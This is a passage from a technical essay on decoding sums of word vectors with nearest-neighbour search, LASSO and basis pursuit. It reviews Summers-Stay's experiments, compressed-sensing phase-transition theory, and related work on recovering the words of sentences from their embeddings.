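Take k random vectors of length 1 in d dimensions, add them, and compare the sum with another random vector that isn't in it. The absent vector's inner product with any one of the k is a chance number, positive or negative, with a typical size of 1/√d, or 0.058 for 300 dimensions. Its inner product with the sum is the total of k such numbers. They partly cancel, so the total has a typical size of

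√(k/d)

which is 0.13 for five words in 300 dimensions.

A decoder compares the sum with every word in the dictionary, so the absent word that matters is the one that scores highest by chance. By the same √(2 ln N) rule that helps to set λ, the highest score among 100,000 absent words is at most about 4.8 × 0.13 = 0.62.

A word in the sum scores 1 for matching itself, plus a random amount from each of the other k − 1 words. For five words, the score is 1, give or take 0.12. The lowest of the five scores is typically about 0.87, well above 0.62.

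*Representing Objects, Relations, and Sequences* (Gallant and Okaywe, 2013) makes the same argument for vectors of random +1s and −1s. If such vectors have 1,000 entries, a word in the sum scores 1,000 plus noise, and an absent word scores noise alone. The noise grows only with the square root of the dimension, so longer vectors make the two easier to tell apart. The margin is small in the paper's ten-dimensional example, where "smart" and "girl" each score 12 against their sum, while the absent words "saw", "gray" and "elephant" score −8, −4 and 4. *A Survey on Hyperdimensional Computing aka Vector Symbolic Architectures, Part I* (2021) describes a fuller theory, which also assumes random vectors and treats the scores of the right word and of all the others as two normal distributions.

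Here is the estimate for 300 dimensions and 100,000 words, next to what happened with word2vec:

| Words in the sum | Best absent word, at most | Weakest true word, typically | Nearest-neighbour success with word2vec |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.93 | 91% |
| 5 | 0.62 | 0.87 | 6% |
| 7 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0% |
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0% |

If the word vectors were random, the words in the sum would rank highest for sums of up to about seven words. At ten words, a few absent words would outrank the weakest word in the sum, but a list of 20 can hold ten wrong words as well as the ten right ones, and the eleventh-best absent word would score only about 0.67. Nearest-neighbour reading would therefore pass this test more often than not with random vectors, even at ten words, but with word2vec it nearly always failed at five.

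Summers-Stay attributes the decline to a larger dictionary filling the space more densely. That is true of random vectors too, and the factor √(2 ln N) already accounts for it. The rest of the explanation is probably that word2vec fills the space unevenly, with many close relatives around each word. This is an inference, since his paper doesn't include a comparison with random vectors, but his lists of neighbours give it some support. The dictionary has separate entries for "Music" and "music", and for "classical", "Classical" and "classical music".

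A few such relatives per word are enough to push a true word off the list. An entry with a similarity of s to a word in the sum gets, on average, s times that word's score. On the estimate above, the strongest of five true words scores about 1.13, so any relative with a similarity of more than 0.77 to it outscores the weakest true word, at 0.87. Sixteen relatives that score this high, spread over the other four words, would push the weakest one off the list of 20. A bigger dictionary adds more spellings and phrases, and so more relatives. LASSO suffers less because it fits the words jointly, so once "music" has a weight, adding "Music" barely improves the fit.

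Word2vec vectors are also spread unevenly across their 300 dimensions. Mu and Viswanath (*All-but-the-Top*, 2017) found that all the vectors in Google's set share a common component of length 0.69, while the average vector has length 2.04. Once that component is subtracted, much of what remains of most vectors lies in a few directions. The scatter of similarities between unrelated words should therefore be larger than 1/√300. If it were as large as for random 100-dimensional vectors, the highest-scoring absent word in a five-word test could score up to 1.07, compared with 0.77 for the weakest true word. Mu and Viswanath recommend subtracting the common component and the few strongest directions before using the vectors. Summers-Stay does not mention this correction.

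### What counted as a success

The scores measure recall, the share of the right answers that a decoder returns, but not precision, the share of the returned answers that are right. Nearest-neighbour reading scored 100% on two-word sums with lists of 20 entries, 18 of which had to be wrong. Someone who didn't already know the two words couldn't have picked them out from the list alone.

Summers-Stay says LASSO's lists usually had far fewer than 20 entries, which he counts as a big advantage, but he gives no figures for their length. LASSO's 100% score for five words out of 100,000 could mean that it returned exactly the right five every time, or the right five along with several others. The weights might have separated the right words from the others, since a word in the sum should have a weight near 1 and a stray word a small one. But he didn't try to recover exact weights in this work,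 as he and his colleagues later noted.

The 2017 experiments also used a single value of λ, 0.2. Its effect depends on the length of the vectors, and he doesn't say whether he rescaled them to length 1. If he left them at their average length of about 2, the inner products were roughly four times larger, and a λ of 0.2 acted like 0.05 would on vectors of length 1. He doesn't name his software either. His parameters L and lambda have the same names as those of the LASSO function in Inria's *Sparse Decomposition Toolbox*, where lambda is by default the usual penalty and L limits the number of steps the solver takes. If he used that function, L = 20 could have stopped the solver before it reached the solution for λ = 0.2.

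The table covers only one setting of LASSO, so it doesn't show the limits of sparse recovery. The 2018 follow-up tried the whole range of λ and recovered dozens of words from the same kind of dictionary. Summers-Stay's *Propositional Deductive Inference by Semantic Vectors* (2019) also used a range of λ, this time for reasoning, and banned negative weights. The ban makes sense for facts, because a fact with a weight of −1 is a reversed implication.

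There is also an oddity in the table that Summers-Stay doesn't explain. LASSO did worse with 1,000 words than with 10,000:

| Words in the sum | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000-word dictionary | 96% | 88% | 76% | 50% |
| 10,000-word dictionary | 99% | 98% | 94% | 83% |

A smaller dictionary contains fewer wrong words, so recovery should be easier. The 33-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The paper doesn't report the number of trials, but with 100 sums per cell, the gap would be about five times its standard error.

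Perhaps the 1,000 entries were the most common words. Mu and Viswanath found that the strongest directions in the vectors largely encode word frequency. Words of similar frequency would then share a component that grows in proportion to k when they are added, instead of partly cancelling. LASSO might fit that shared part with a few words that weren't in the sum. This is a guess, since Summers-Stay doesn't say how he chose the dictionaries. Which words are in a dictionary can affect the difficulty as much as how many there are.

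### Sums of facts

The second experiment used facts instead of words. Summers-Stay added up between one and ten randomly chosen difference vectors and used LASSO to recover the corresponding facts. The largest dictionary was the full knowledge base of 906,000 facts. The figures below come from the paper's table of relations "accurately recalled" and appear to be percentages of successful trials, as before.

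| Dictionary | 1 fact | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 98 | 97 | 91 | 90 | 79 | 54 | 30 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 98 | 95 | 88 | 85 | 70 | 51 | 27 | 7 | 4 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 91 | 42 | 30 | 19 | 9 | 7 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 906,000 | 100 | 60 | 25 | 15 | 10 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

LASSO recovered the words in a sum of three every time, but with 100,000 facts it recovered the facts in a sum of three 42% of the time. With the full knowledge base, it failed on sums of two facts in 40% of trials.

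One of the two reasons Summers-Stay gives is that a sum of k facts contains 2k entities. This can't be the main reason, because with the smallest dictionary LASSO recovered five facts 91% of the time but ten words only 50% of the time. Each fact is one column of the matrix and needs one weight, however many entities it contains.

His other reason is that sums of differences can be ambiguous in principle. Suppose a knowledge base lists red and green as colours of both apples and leaves. Then

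(red − apple) + (green − leaf) = (green − apple) + (red − leaf)

Both sides contain the same four vectors with the same signs, so no decoder can tell which pair of facts went in. Better embeddings or more dimensions wouldn't help, because the information is missing from the sum. LASSO can't choose between the pairs either, because they fit equally well and have the same total weight. A mixture with a weight of one half on all four facts also fits equally well and has the same total weight, and it would count as a success under a scoring rule that ignores extra entries.

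Zhao, Kaba and colleagues (2018), in *Sparse Recovery over Graph Incidence Matrices*, worked out exactly when this happens. Draw each entity as a point and each fact as a line between two points. The four facts about apples and leaves then form a closed loop: apple, red, leaf, green and back to apple. Zhao and his co-authors studied the case where every entity has a coordinate of its own, so that nothing is lost by squeezing many entities into few dimensions. They proved that every set of s facts is the unique shortest explanation of its sum if and only if

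s < g/2

where g is the number of lines in the shortest loop. For a particular set of facts, basis pursuit recovers every possible weighting if and only if the set contains fewer than half of the lines in every loop. The pair (apple, red) and (leaf, green) contains exactly half of a loop of four, so it fails.

Two sets of facts with the same sum in that setting also have the same sum in word2vec, so the condition is an upper limit on what Summers-Stay's method can guarantee. The limit is low because a large knowledge base will almost certainly contain a loop of three or four facts, which restricts the guarantee to single facts. This doesn't make most sums of two facts ambiguous, since two facts drawn at random will seldom belong to the same short loop. But more facts among the same entities mean more short loops, which may be part of why the larger dictionaries did so badly.

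Similarity between facts is probably a bigger part. Two facts about the same entity, such as red − apple and green − apple, have a cosine of 0.5 even if "red" and "green" are completely unrelated, because both contain −apple. An entity with a thousand facts contributes a thousand columns that resemble each other. Facts with no entity in common can also be similar. Summers-Stay points out that the vector from "bear" to "hiker" is very similar to the one from "shark" to "snorkeler", since both lead from a predator to a tourist. He wanted the program to use such analogies when a fact is missing, but when the task is to recover the facts in a sum, an analogous fact is a wrong answer that fits almost as well as the right one.

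### Finding a path

The third experiment tested the reasoning. The 906,000 facts came from Cyc and ConceptNet, two large databases of common-sense knowledge, and included every simple fact whose two entities he could match to a vector. He picked pairs of entities known to be connected by a chain of one to seven facts and measured how often the system found a chain.

| Facts in the knowledge base | 1 step | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
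|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 78 | 32 | 33 | 20 | 27 | 20 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 92 | 46 | 46 | 21 | 31 | 17 |
| 906,000 | 100 | 65 | 37 | 35 | 22 | 30 | 31 |

One step is easy because the vector to decode is itself a column of the dictionary. With the full knowledge base, the success rate dropped to 65% at two steps and 37% at three.

After that the success rate stopped falling steadily, and it was higher at seven steps than at five. For sums of seven random facts, it was only 1%. One reason for the difference may be that a path has more than one right answer. The middle terms cancel, so the vector to decode is always the difference of two entities, however long the chain, and any set of facts that connects them is a correct answer. Some pairs at seven steps may also have had a shorter connection, since the paper doesn't say that seven was the minimum.

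It is also unclear how strict the test was. LASSO returns facts in no particular order, so Summers-Stay ordered them with a shortest-path search over all the entities in them. The search could step between any two entities, so it always found a path. A step was short if LASSO had returned a fact linking the two entities, and otherwise its length depended on the distance between their vectors. The paper doesn't state whether a path with a jump from "songwriter" to "musician" counted as a chain.

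He also tried the system on questions. To ask what colour apples are, he subtracted "apple" from the sum of six colour words. The solver returned apple–red with a weight of 1.00, apple–green with 0.99 and apple–yellow with 0.72, followed by a fact linking "cordon bleu" to "blue" with 0.08. The three right answers have much larger weights than the wrong one, which is some evidence that the weights can usefully rank facts. But the output isn't a decomposition of the query vector, because the three apple facts subtract "apple" 2.71 times rather than once, and no fact includes "orange" or "purple".

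An ordinary graph search would have found a path between every pair in the path experiment, because the pairs were chosen for being connected. The argument for using vectors is that they can bridge gaps where the knowledge base has no exact link, but none of the three experiments measured that. Summers-Stay planned to test the system on question-answering datasets and wrote that its performance on longer chains needed to improve.

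## The 2018 test: dozens of words, and when an exact answer is the right one

The 2017 experiments ran LASSO at a single penalty and checked only whether the right words appeared somewhere on its list. In 2018, Summers-Stay and colleagues tried the full range of penalties and also asked for the exact weights. They report how many words each method can recover from an average of 300-dimensional vectors when the dictionary has 100,000 words:

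| Method | Words recoverable |
|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 2 |
| LASSO with λ = 0.02 | 5 |
| LASSO over all λ from 0 to 1, then an exact solution | 36 |

### Ending with a system of equations

Their method has four steps:

1. Rescale the sum to length 1. The word vectors already have length 1.
2. Run LASSO for many values of λ between 0 and 1, and collect every word that gets a non-zero weight at any of them.
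3. Keep the d words with the largest weights, which means 300 words for 300-dimensional vectors.
4. Solve the d equations for the d unknown weights, then undo the rescaling.

Values of λ from 0 to 1 cover every solution that contains any words. LASSO sets every weight to zero once λ reaches the largest inner product between the sum and a word, and that inner product can't exceed 1 when all the vectors have length 1.

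The last step solves 300 linear equations for the weights of the 300 candidate words. The candidates' 300-dimensional vectors are linearly independent, so only one set of weights produces a given sum. If all 36 true words are among the candidates, the solution gives them their exact weights and gives the other 264 words zero. If even one true word is missing, the solution still reproduces the sum exactly, but it nearly always gives non-zero weights to all 300 candidates.

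Solving LASSO for many values of λ with a large dictionary is slow, so Summers-Stay and his co-authors used dual polytope projection, which finds words that are certain to have zero weight so that the solver can ignore them. Wang, Wonka and Ye developed the method in *Lasso Screening Rules via Dual Polytope Projection* (2012).

The shortcut relies on the test for a LASSO solution. Divide the residual by λ, and a word can have a non-zero weight only if its inner product with the result is exactly 1 or −1. Wang and colleagues prove that when λ falls from λ₀ to a smaller value, this rescaled residual moves by at most

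‖z‖ × (1/λ − 1/λ₀)

where ‖z‖ is the length of the sum. A word of length 1 whose inner product is further than this from 1 and −1 can't reach either of them, so the solver can drop it.

In the toy dictionary with "telescope", z = (1, 1, 0) has length 1.41. At λ = 1 every weight is zero, so the rescaled residual is z itself. Its inner product is 0.6 with "telescope" and 0 with "camera". Moving to λ = 0.8 raises 1/λ by 0.25, which can change these inner products by at most 1.41 × 0.25 = 0.35. Neither word can reach 1, so the solver needs to consider only the two scientists. It then uses the solution at 0.8 to screen the words for the next λ. The steps in λ have to shrink as λ falls, because the limit depends on the change in 1/λ. Reaching λ = 0.01 by raising 1/λ by 0.25 each time would take about 400 steps.

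This kind of screening never drops a word that belongs in the LASSO solution, so it saves time without changing the result. The improvement from 5 words to 36 must instead come from trying small values of λ, pooling the candidates, and solving exactly at the end.

Pooling is useful because words enter and leave the solution as λ falls. If the list at one λ contains all the true words with the right signs, basis pursuit would also have recovered the sum. This is because the rescaled residual at that λ has an inner product of 1 with every true word (or −1 if its weight is negative) and at most 1 in absolute value with all the others, so it can serve as the vector h that guarantees success. A single value of λ therefore can't do better than basis pursuit, but a pooled list can if it contains all the true words when no single solution does.

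### What they recovered

The figure of 36 needs some caution because Summers-Stay and his co-authors don't say what success rate they required to call a number of words "recoverable". The figures for the two older methods match the largest sums that each method decoded in every trial in 2017, with a dictionary of the same size. They may come from that experiment, in which case the λ of 0.02 is probably a mistake for 0.2.

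The main experiments used embeddings from Bar-Ilan University with 25, 100, 300 and 600 dimensions, and dictionaries of 1,000, 10,000 and 538,116 words. More dimensions and smaller dictionaries both made it possible to recover longer sums. Google's 300-dimensional word2vec vectors gave similar results. Summers-Stay and his co-authors averaged ten runs of each experiment, which is enough to show a trend but not to establish reliability. A method that succeeds in all ten runs could plausibly still have a true failure rate as high as 26%.

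Most sets worth storing consist of related words. To imitate this, they picked a word at random and averaged a random half of its nearest neighbours, so the average left out many words similar to those in it. With the largest dictionary they recovered more than 90 words, compared with about 20 for unrelated words, although the similar words might be expected to make recovery harder. One reason may be that 90 words and their 90 unused neighbours make only 180 candidates, few enough for the final equations to separate in 300 dimensions.

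The most striking example is Wikipedia's list of fruits, which had 90 entries. The method recovers the whole list from a single 600-dimensional vector, as long as every fruit has a vector in the dictionary. If each fruit has its own weight, the method recovers the weights exactly too.

Six hundred numbers have plenty of room to hold 90 words, and the difficulty lies in recovering them. Specifying which 90 words out of 538,116 are in a set takes about 1,250 bits, or roughly two bits per number, and computers usually store each number with 32 bits.

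### Why recovery fails so abruptly

As a sum gets longer, recovery goes from almost always right to almost always wrong over a narrow range of k. Compressed sensing researchers call this a phase transition. Summers-Stay and his co-authors took their explanation from *Precise Undersampling Theorems* (Donoho and Tanner, 2010), which derives the transition by counting the faces of a solid.

The solid contains every list of N weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1. It is called a cross-polytope, and with three words it is an octahedron. Each of its 2N corners gives one word a weight of 1 or −1 and every other word zero. Multiplying by A maps the solid from N dimensions to d, and its corners become the word vectors and their negatives. Some faces stay on the surface, while others end up inside.

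Basis pursuit recovers a sum of k words exactly when the face that has those words as its corners, with the signs of their weights, stays on the surface. This is the signed version of the condition Khodak gives for non-negative weights. The share of sums that basis pursuit recovers is therefore

(number of faces with k corners after squashing) / (number before)

In the toy dictionary with "telescope", each sum of two signed words corresponds to an edge. Six pairs of words with four choices of signs make 24 edges. In three dimensions 18 of them stay on the surface, so basis pursuit recovers three quarters of the signed pairs. It fails on "astronomer" plus "camera" and returns 1.25 "telescope" plus 0.25 "astronomer", because those weights have a smaller sum, 1.5 instead of 2. The dictionary with "astrophysicist" also keeps 18 of its 24 edges, but it loses a different six, including the edge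 between the two scientists.

Nobody can count the faces for 100,000 words one by one. If the dictionary consists of random, normally distributed numbers, however, the share can be worked out in theory. In *Counting faces of randomly-projected polytopes when the projection radically lowers dimension* (Donoho and Tanner, 2005), they prove that when N is much larger than d, and both k and N are large, nearly all the faces survive if d is above

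2k ln(N/d)

and nearly all typical faces are at risk once d is below it. Wainwright's rule for LASSO, 2k ln(N − k), has the whole dictionary inside the logarithm, while this one has only the ratio of N to d. The difference matters in practice. For 10,000 words in 300 dimensions, Wainwright's rule allows 16 words and this one allows 43. Wainwright's rule is stricter because it covers noisy sums and requires LASSO to select exactly the right words at a positive λ.

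The formula is an approximation for very large dictionaries, and Donoho and Tanner also provide an exact curve. Summers-Stay and his co-authors used the curve to predict that, with a dictionary of 10,000 words, most sums could be recovered up to a length of 11 words at 100 dimensions, 41 at 300 and 97 at 600. They say their experiments matched the predictions fairly well. The table applies the same curve to other dictionaries. Each entry is the number of words at which basis pursuit should recover a sum of random vectors about half the time.

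| Dictionary | 100 dimensions | 300 dimensions | 600 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 19 | 87 | 263 |
| 10,000 | 11 | 41 | 97 |
| 100,000 | 7 | 26 | 58 |
| 538,116 | 6 | 20 | 45 |

Doubling the dimension more than doubles the number of words that basis pursuit can recover from a sum, while making the dictionary ten times larger reduces that number by between a third and two thirds. The prediction of 20 words for the largest dictionary in 300 dimensions agrees with the 20 or so unrelated words that Summers-Stay and his co-authors recovered. They also recovered 36 words from a dictionary of 100,000, well above the predicted 26. Pooling candidates from many values of λ could explain the difference, as could a lenient definition of "recoverable".

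### Do real word vectors behave like random ones?

Summers-Stay and his co-authors argue that the theory should apply because their word vectors are well described by a normal distribution with a mean of zero. Mu and Viswanath found that Google's vectors share a large common component, which suggests that that description doesn't fit every embedding.

There is some reason to expect the theory to hold anyway. In *Observed Universality of Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Geometry*, Donoho and Tanner (2009) ran 2,948,000 optimizations on eight other kinds of random dictionary, including ones made of coin flips or rows from a Fourier matrix. The 50% success line fell in almost the same place for every kind, and the small differences shrank as the problems got larger.

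Stretching the vectors doesn't affect basis pursuit. If you multiply every word vector and the sum by the same invertible matrix, the same weights still reproduce the sum, and their total doesn't change. A cloud of vectors stretched in some directions is therefore no harder to decode than a round one. This may partly explain why sparse regression does so much better than nearest-neighbour reading, which relies on similarities that stretching distorts.

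Clusters of related words are a more serious departure from the rule's assumptions. Donoho and Tanner caution that all their dictionaries had "weak independence", and they give a trivial example where the rule fails, a dictionary whose entries are all 1. The embeddings of "Music" and a slight variant of it are closer to that case than two random vectors are. The agreement at 20 words suggests that clusters do little harm when recovering words from sums of unrelated words, but it is a single comparison.

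The theory also gives a stricter limit, below which basis pursuit recovers *every* sum, not just most. For a dictionary of 10,000 words, Summers-Stay and his co-authors put it at 3, 11 and 25 words for 100, 300 and 600 dimensions. In the toy dictionary the limit is one word, since all eight corners stay on the surface but six edges don't. *Counting faces* shows that as the dictionary grows relative to the dimension, the limit for most sums approaches e (about 2.7) times the limit for every sum. According to *Living on the edge* (2013), the stricter limit is a proven lower bound, and it is still an open question whether there is a sharp threshold for recovering every sum.

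The stricter limit probably doesn't hold for real words. It requires every face to survive, and one word that can replace two others, as "astrophysicist" did, is enough to eliminate a face with two corners. So "always" is best read as a statement about a dictionary of random vectors the same size as the real one.

### When to believe the answer

These results show how often a method succeeds. But someone who has decoded one sum wants to know whether that answer is right, and they may not know how many words the sum contains.

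The number of words an exact answer needs is what helps us judge whether it is the right one. A perfect fit isn't enough, because the final step of the 2018 method fits any target exactly, even noise.

The subtraction argument for the uniqueness of sparse answers also works for two answers of different lengths. Suppose two different lists of words, with some weights, both reproduce z exactly. Subtracting one weighted sum from the other gives zero, and because the answers differ, at least one weight in the difference isn't zero, so the words on the two lists, taken together, are linearly dependent. In a dictionary in general position, any d or fewer vectors are linearly independent, so the two lists must contain at least d + 1 different words between them.

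In 300 dimensions, that means two different exact answers must together contain at least 301 words. If a decoder returns an exact answer with 36 words, any other exact answer must have at least 265 different words. Someone who knows the vector came from a sentence can rule out an answer that long and be certain of all 36 words and their weights.

An exact answer that is partly right is even less plausible than one that is completely wrong. Words on both lists count only once towards the 301, so if 30 of the 36 words were correct, the true list would need at least 295 words.

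It also explains why "astronomer" plus "physicist" could have another two-word answer in the three-dimensional toy example. In 300 dimensions, a sum can't have two exact two-word answers.

The proof works the same way whether the words came from LASSO, orthogonal matching pursuit or a lucky guess, and checking them takes one weighted sum. But the reader has to know something about where the vector came from, because a long article can easily contain more than 265 different words, and for its sum the proof does not rule out that a 36-word answer is wrong.

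You can also tell from the number of words whether the decoder has failed. If the 2018 method misses one of the true words, its exact solution will typically use all 300 candidates. The proof then guarantees only that any other answer needs at least one word, which we already knew.

### Dictionaries that aren't in general position

Trained vectors are long lists of decimals, so 300 of them are extremely unlikely to be exactly linearly dependent. But people can build dependence into a dictionary. In the toy dictionary, "telescope" is exactly 0.6 "astronomer" plus 0.8 "camera", so the same sum has a one-word answer and a two-word answer, which together use only three words.

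Summers-Stay and his co-authors suggest adding a missing word such as "nashi" to the dictionary by building its vector from the words in its definition, which would have the same effect. If that vector is a weighted sum of a few existing ones, then "nashi" and its definition are both short, exact answers, and no decoder can determine which of them went into the sum. The dictionary of facts from 2017 has the same flaw, since any four facts that form a loop are linearly dependent.

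Two words with identical vectors are the simplest case. Swapping one for the other doesn't change the sum, so the proof doesn't guarantee which one was in it.

### Noise and rounding

With noise, no short answer fits exactly, so the proof doesn't strictly apply. Summers-Stay and his co-authors used their largest dictionary and added varying amounts of noise to averages of 300-dimensional vectors. They describe their method as robust to noise, but some arithmetic shows that its final step is sensitive to it.

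When a sum of 36 unrelated words is rescaled to length 1, each word has a weight of about 0.17. Storing the sum to two decimal places changes each of its 300 numbers by about 0.003, and the whole vector by about 0.05, or 5% of its length.

Each candidate's weight depends on the part of its vector that the other candidates can't reproduce. With 300 random candidates in 300 dimensions, the other 299 leave only one direction free, and the part of the candidate's vector in that direction has a typical length of 0.06. An error of 0.003 in that direction changes the weight by about 0.003/0.06 = 0.05. The 264 wrong candidates therefore get weights of around 0.05 instead of zero, and a few get much more.

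When the fit includes only the 36 correct words, the part of each vector that the others can't reproduce has a length of about 0.94, and the error in each weight falls to 0.003. So it helps to drop the candidates with small weights, refit the rest, and check whether the residual is about as large as the known noise.

A short list that fits this well is still strong evidence that the list is right, at least with random vectors. There are about 3 × 10¹³⁸ ways to choose 36 words from 100,000, but the best list that shares no words with the true one should leave a residual of about 25% of the sum's length. The expected number of such lists that get within 10% is about 10⁻¹⁰⁴. With rounding to two decimals, the true list leaves a residual of about 5%, so a completely different list has no realistic chance of fitting as well.

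### Near-duplicates

Replacing one word with a close relative adds much less error. If "Music" has a similarity of 0.98 to "music", using the wrong one in the 36-word sum adds an error of only 3.3% of the sum's length. Combined with the rounding error, this raises the residual from about 4.7% to 5.8%. A reader who accepts any list that fits to within 6% would accept both lists.

Comparing the two lists usually identifies the right one, because random noise rarely points in the direction that separates two particular words. Here the noise in that direction is about 0.003, and it would have to exceed 0.017 for the comparison to pick "Music". But if the two words had a similarity of 0.999, the limit would drop to about 0.0037, and the comparison would pick the wrong word about one time in ten.

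Noise that isn't random can do more damage. If an error points straight from "music" to "Music" and is half as long as the gap between them, the best fit gives half the weight to each.

Mousavi and colleagues state that, for any dictionary with a strong enough restricted isometry property, the error in the weights recovered from a noisy sum is at most proportional to the noise. Trained word vectors lack that property, so the guarantee doesn't cover this case. A cautious reader might therefore trust the 36 recovered words as a set of meanings, without relying on the spelling or the exact synonym.

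### A word missing from the dictionary

Summers-Stay and his co-authors say that a word missing from the dictionary acts like noise. One word out of 36 accounts for about 17% of the length of the sum, more than three times the rounding error above.

The proof still rules out a short exact answer that is wrong. Suppose we add the missing word to the dictionary, and assume the larger dictionary is also in general position. The true answer has 36 words, so any other exact answer must have at least 265. The original dictionary lacks one of the 36 words, so it has no short exact answer. Finding a short exact answer is therefore evidence that no component is missing.

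An approximate answer offers less protection when a word is missing from the dictionary, because the missing word, unlike random noise, resembles other words. If the closest word in the dictionary has a similarity of 0.6 to the missing one, the best fit gives that closest word about 0.6 of a normal weight and leaves a residual of about 13%. The decoder then lists a plausible word that was never in the sum. The only signs of the error are the word's low weight and the large residual, which are hard to interpret if the original weights were unequal.

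### Unique answers that nobody can find

The limit on uniqueness, d/2 or 150 words in 300 dimensions, doesn't depend on the size of the dictionary.

The limit on how many words fast algorithms can find is much lower, and it falls as the dictionary grows. In 300 dimensions, the curve for random vectors gives a limit of 41 words for a dictionary of 10,000 and 20 for one of 538,116. For a dictionary of a billion words it would be about 10, while the limit on uniqueness would still be 150.

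Donoho and Tanner describe the same gap in terms of measurements. To determine k unknown non-zero entries uniquely, 2k + 1 random measurements are enough, but linear programming needs roughly 2k ln(N/d) to find them.

A sum of 100 unrelated words in 300 dimensions falls into this gap. Its correct decomposition is the only one with 200 words or fewer, and anyone given it could check it in a fraction of a second. But basis pursuit would almost certainly return a different list, probably one of 300 words that also fits the sum perfectly.

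Even the limit of 150 is conservative for typical sums, because it has to hold for every possible list of words. If someone adds 250 randomly chosen vectors, the probability that another list of fewer than 300 words has the same sum is zero. However, no known fast method would find the true list in a large dictionary.

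## Recovering the words of real sentences and reviews

Unlike a set of randomly chosen words, a real sentence repeats words, mixes "the" and "of" with rarer words, and usually has a topic, so its words tend to be related. In 2016, White and his co-authors decoded the summed GloVe vectors of real sentences with a greedy algorithm, which makes the best available choice at each step without looking ahead. They used a greedy search because their algorithm returns a bag of words instead of fractional weights, and finding the best bag exactly is NP-hard.

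Greedy search can fail even on the toy vocabulary of "horse", "run" and "ride". Suppose a greedy method adds whichever whole word brings the total closest to the target, and stops when no further word brings it closer. If the target is "horse" plus "run", its squared distance is 97 from "horse", 156 from "run" and 37 from "ride", so the method picks "ride". Adding either of the other words would then increase the distance, so the method stops with "ride" as its only word, which is wrong.

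White and his co-authors describe their demonstration on a large corpus as qualitative. They wanted to let people who store texts as sums of word embeddings use classical search methods, which work on words. They also saw recovering the bag of words as a step towards recovering the whole sentence.

### Sentences against full reviews

Arora and colleagues measured recovery on two standard collections of film reviews. SST, the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, contains single sentences, while IMDB contains whole reviews, which are on average more than ten times as long. They took 200 documents from each, summed each document's word vectors, and used basis pursuit to recover the words from the sum. They repeated this for vectors of 50, 100, 200 and so on up to 1,600 dimensions.

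They compared trained vectors with random ones. The trained vectors were Squared Norm (SN) vectors, which have a training objective similar to GloVe's. They trained these on Amazon product reviews because the language is close to that of film reviews. The random vectors, called Rademacher vectors, had entries of +1/√d or −1/√d, chosen with equal probability.

Their measure of success was the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

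F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a sentence has 20 different words, and a decoder returns 25 words, 18 of them correct. The precision is 0.72, the recall is 0.9 and the F1 score is 0.8. Unlike the recall used in 2017, the F1 score falls when a decoder returns extra words. A decoder that returned 300 words, including all 20 correct ones, would have an F1 score of 0.125.

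The trained vectors reached near-perfect recovery with half as many dimensions as the random ones needed.

Donoho and Tanner's curve for random vectors suggests that a sentence of 20 different words from a dictionary of 10,000 needs between 100 and 300 dimensions. The curve depends only on the ratios between k, d and N. It shows that 100 dimensions are enough for 19 words from a dictionary of 1,000, so 1,000 dimensions should be enough for 190 words from a dictionary of 10,000. A long review therefore needs roughly a thousand random dimensions.

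The trained vectors' advantage depends on the text being real. In another experiment, Arora and colleagues fixed the dimension at 200 and decoded 1,000 bags of words, some from SST and IMDB and others made by picking words at random. The trained vectors did better than the random vectors on the real documents but worse on the randomly picked words. Related words also helped in the 2018 word-list experiments, where Summers-Stay and his co-authors could recover the words from far longer sums when the words were neighbours than when they were unrelated.

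### Other embeddings, and why vector length matters

SN vectors trained on product reviews are well suited to film reviews. So Arora and colleagues also tested published word2vec vectors trained on Google News, published GloVe vectors trained on Common Crawl (a large collection of web pages), and vectors they trained on Wikipedia and the Amazon reviews. All had 300 dimensions and the same number of words, and the test documents used only words that every embedding contained.

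The widely used embeddings matched random vectors on the SST sentences and beat them on the IMDB reviews, but only when every word vector was rescaled to length 1. SN vectors did best and were the only ones that did well without rescaling. The twofold saving in dimensions therefore applies to SN vectors, and the advantage of the more popular embeddings is less clear. The tie on SST may only mean that the test was too easy, because 300 random dimensions should be plenty for a short sentence.

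Rescaling probably matters because basis pursuit chooses the solution with the smallest total weight. Suppose two words have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a third has the short vector (0.4, 0.4). If the text is just the third word, the correct solution has a total weight of 1, but 0.4 of each of the other two words gives the same vector with a total of 0.8, so basis pursuit returns those two words instead. Rescaled to length 1, the third vector is (0.71, 0.71). Producing it from the other two words now takes a total weight of 1.41, so basis pursuit returns the correct word.

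A decoder can make this correction even if the text's vector is a sum of unscaled word vectors. It rescales the dictionary, runs basis pursuit, and divides each weight by the original length of that word's vector. Rescaling changes the sizes of the weights, but the success of basis pursuit doesn't depend on those sizes.

### Why the result was surprising

Training gives words with similar uses similar vectors, so trained vectors have high coherence and lack the restricted isometry property. The usual recovery guarantees require low coherence or restricted isometry, so they don't explain the result.

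A weaker kind of guarantee allows some bad sets of words as long as a typical set has dissimilar vectors. Khodak, a co-author of the 2018 paper whose thesis gives a fuller account of the work, explains that this doesn't help either. The sets here are the words in each document, and training gives high inner products to the vectors of words that occur together in documents.

Two exact answers to the same problem differ by a list of word weights that makes the weighted embeddings sum to the zero vector. Basis pursuit recovers a set of words, whatever their weights and signs, if and only if every such list, except the all-zero one, has less total absolute weight on the words in the set than on the words outside it. This condition is the null space property, and it doesn't depend on similarity.

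In the toy dictionary with "telescope", every such list is a multiple of

telescope − 0.6 astronomer − 0.8 camera = 0

The two scientists have an absolute weight of 0.6, against 1.8 for the other words, so basis pursuit recovers them. With "astrophysicist" in its place, the list is

astrophysicist − 0.7 astronomer − 0.7 physicist − 0.14 camera = 0

and the scientists have 1.4 against 1.14, so it fails.

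This test is hard to apply to a real dictionary because there are too many lists to check. But counts are never negative, which leads to a condition that a computer can check.

### The hyperplane condition

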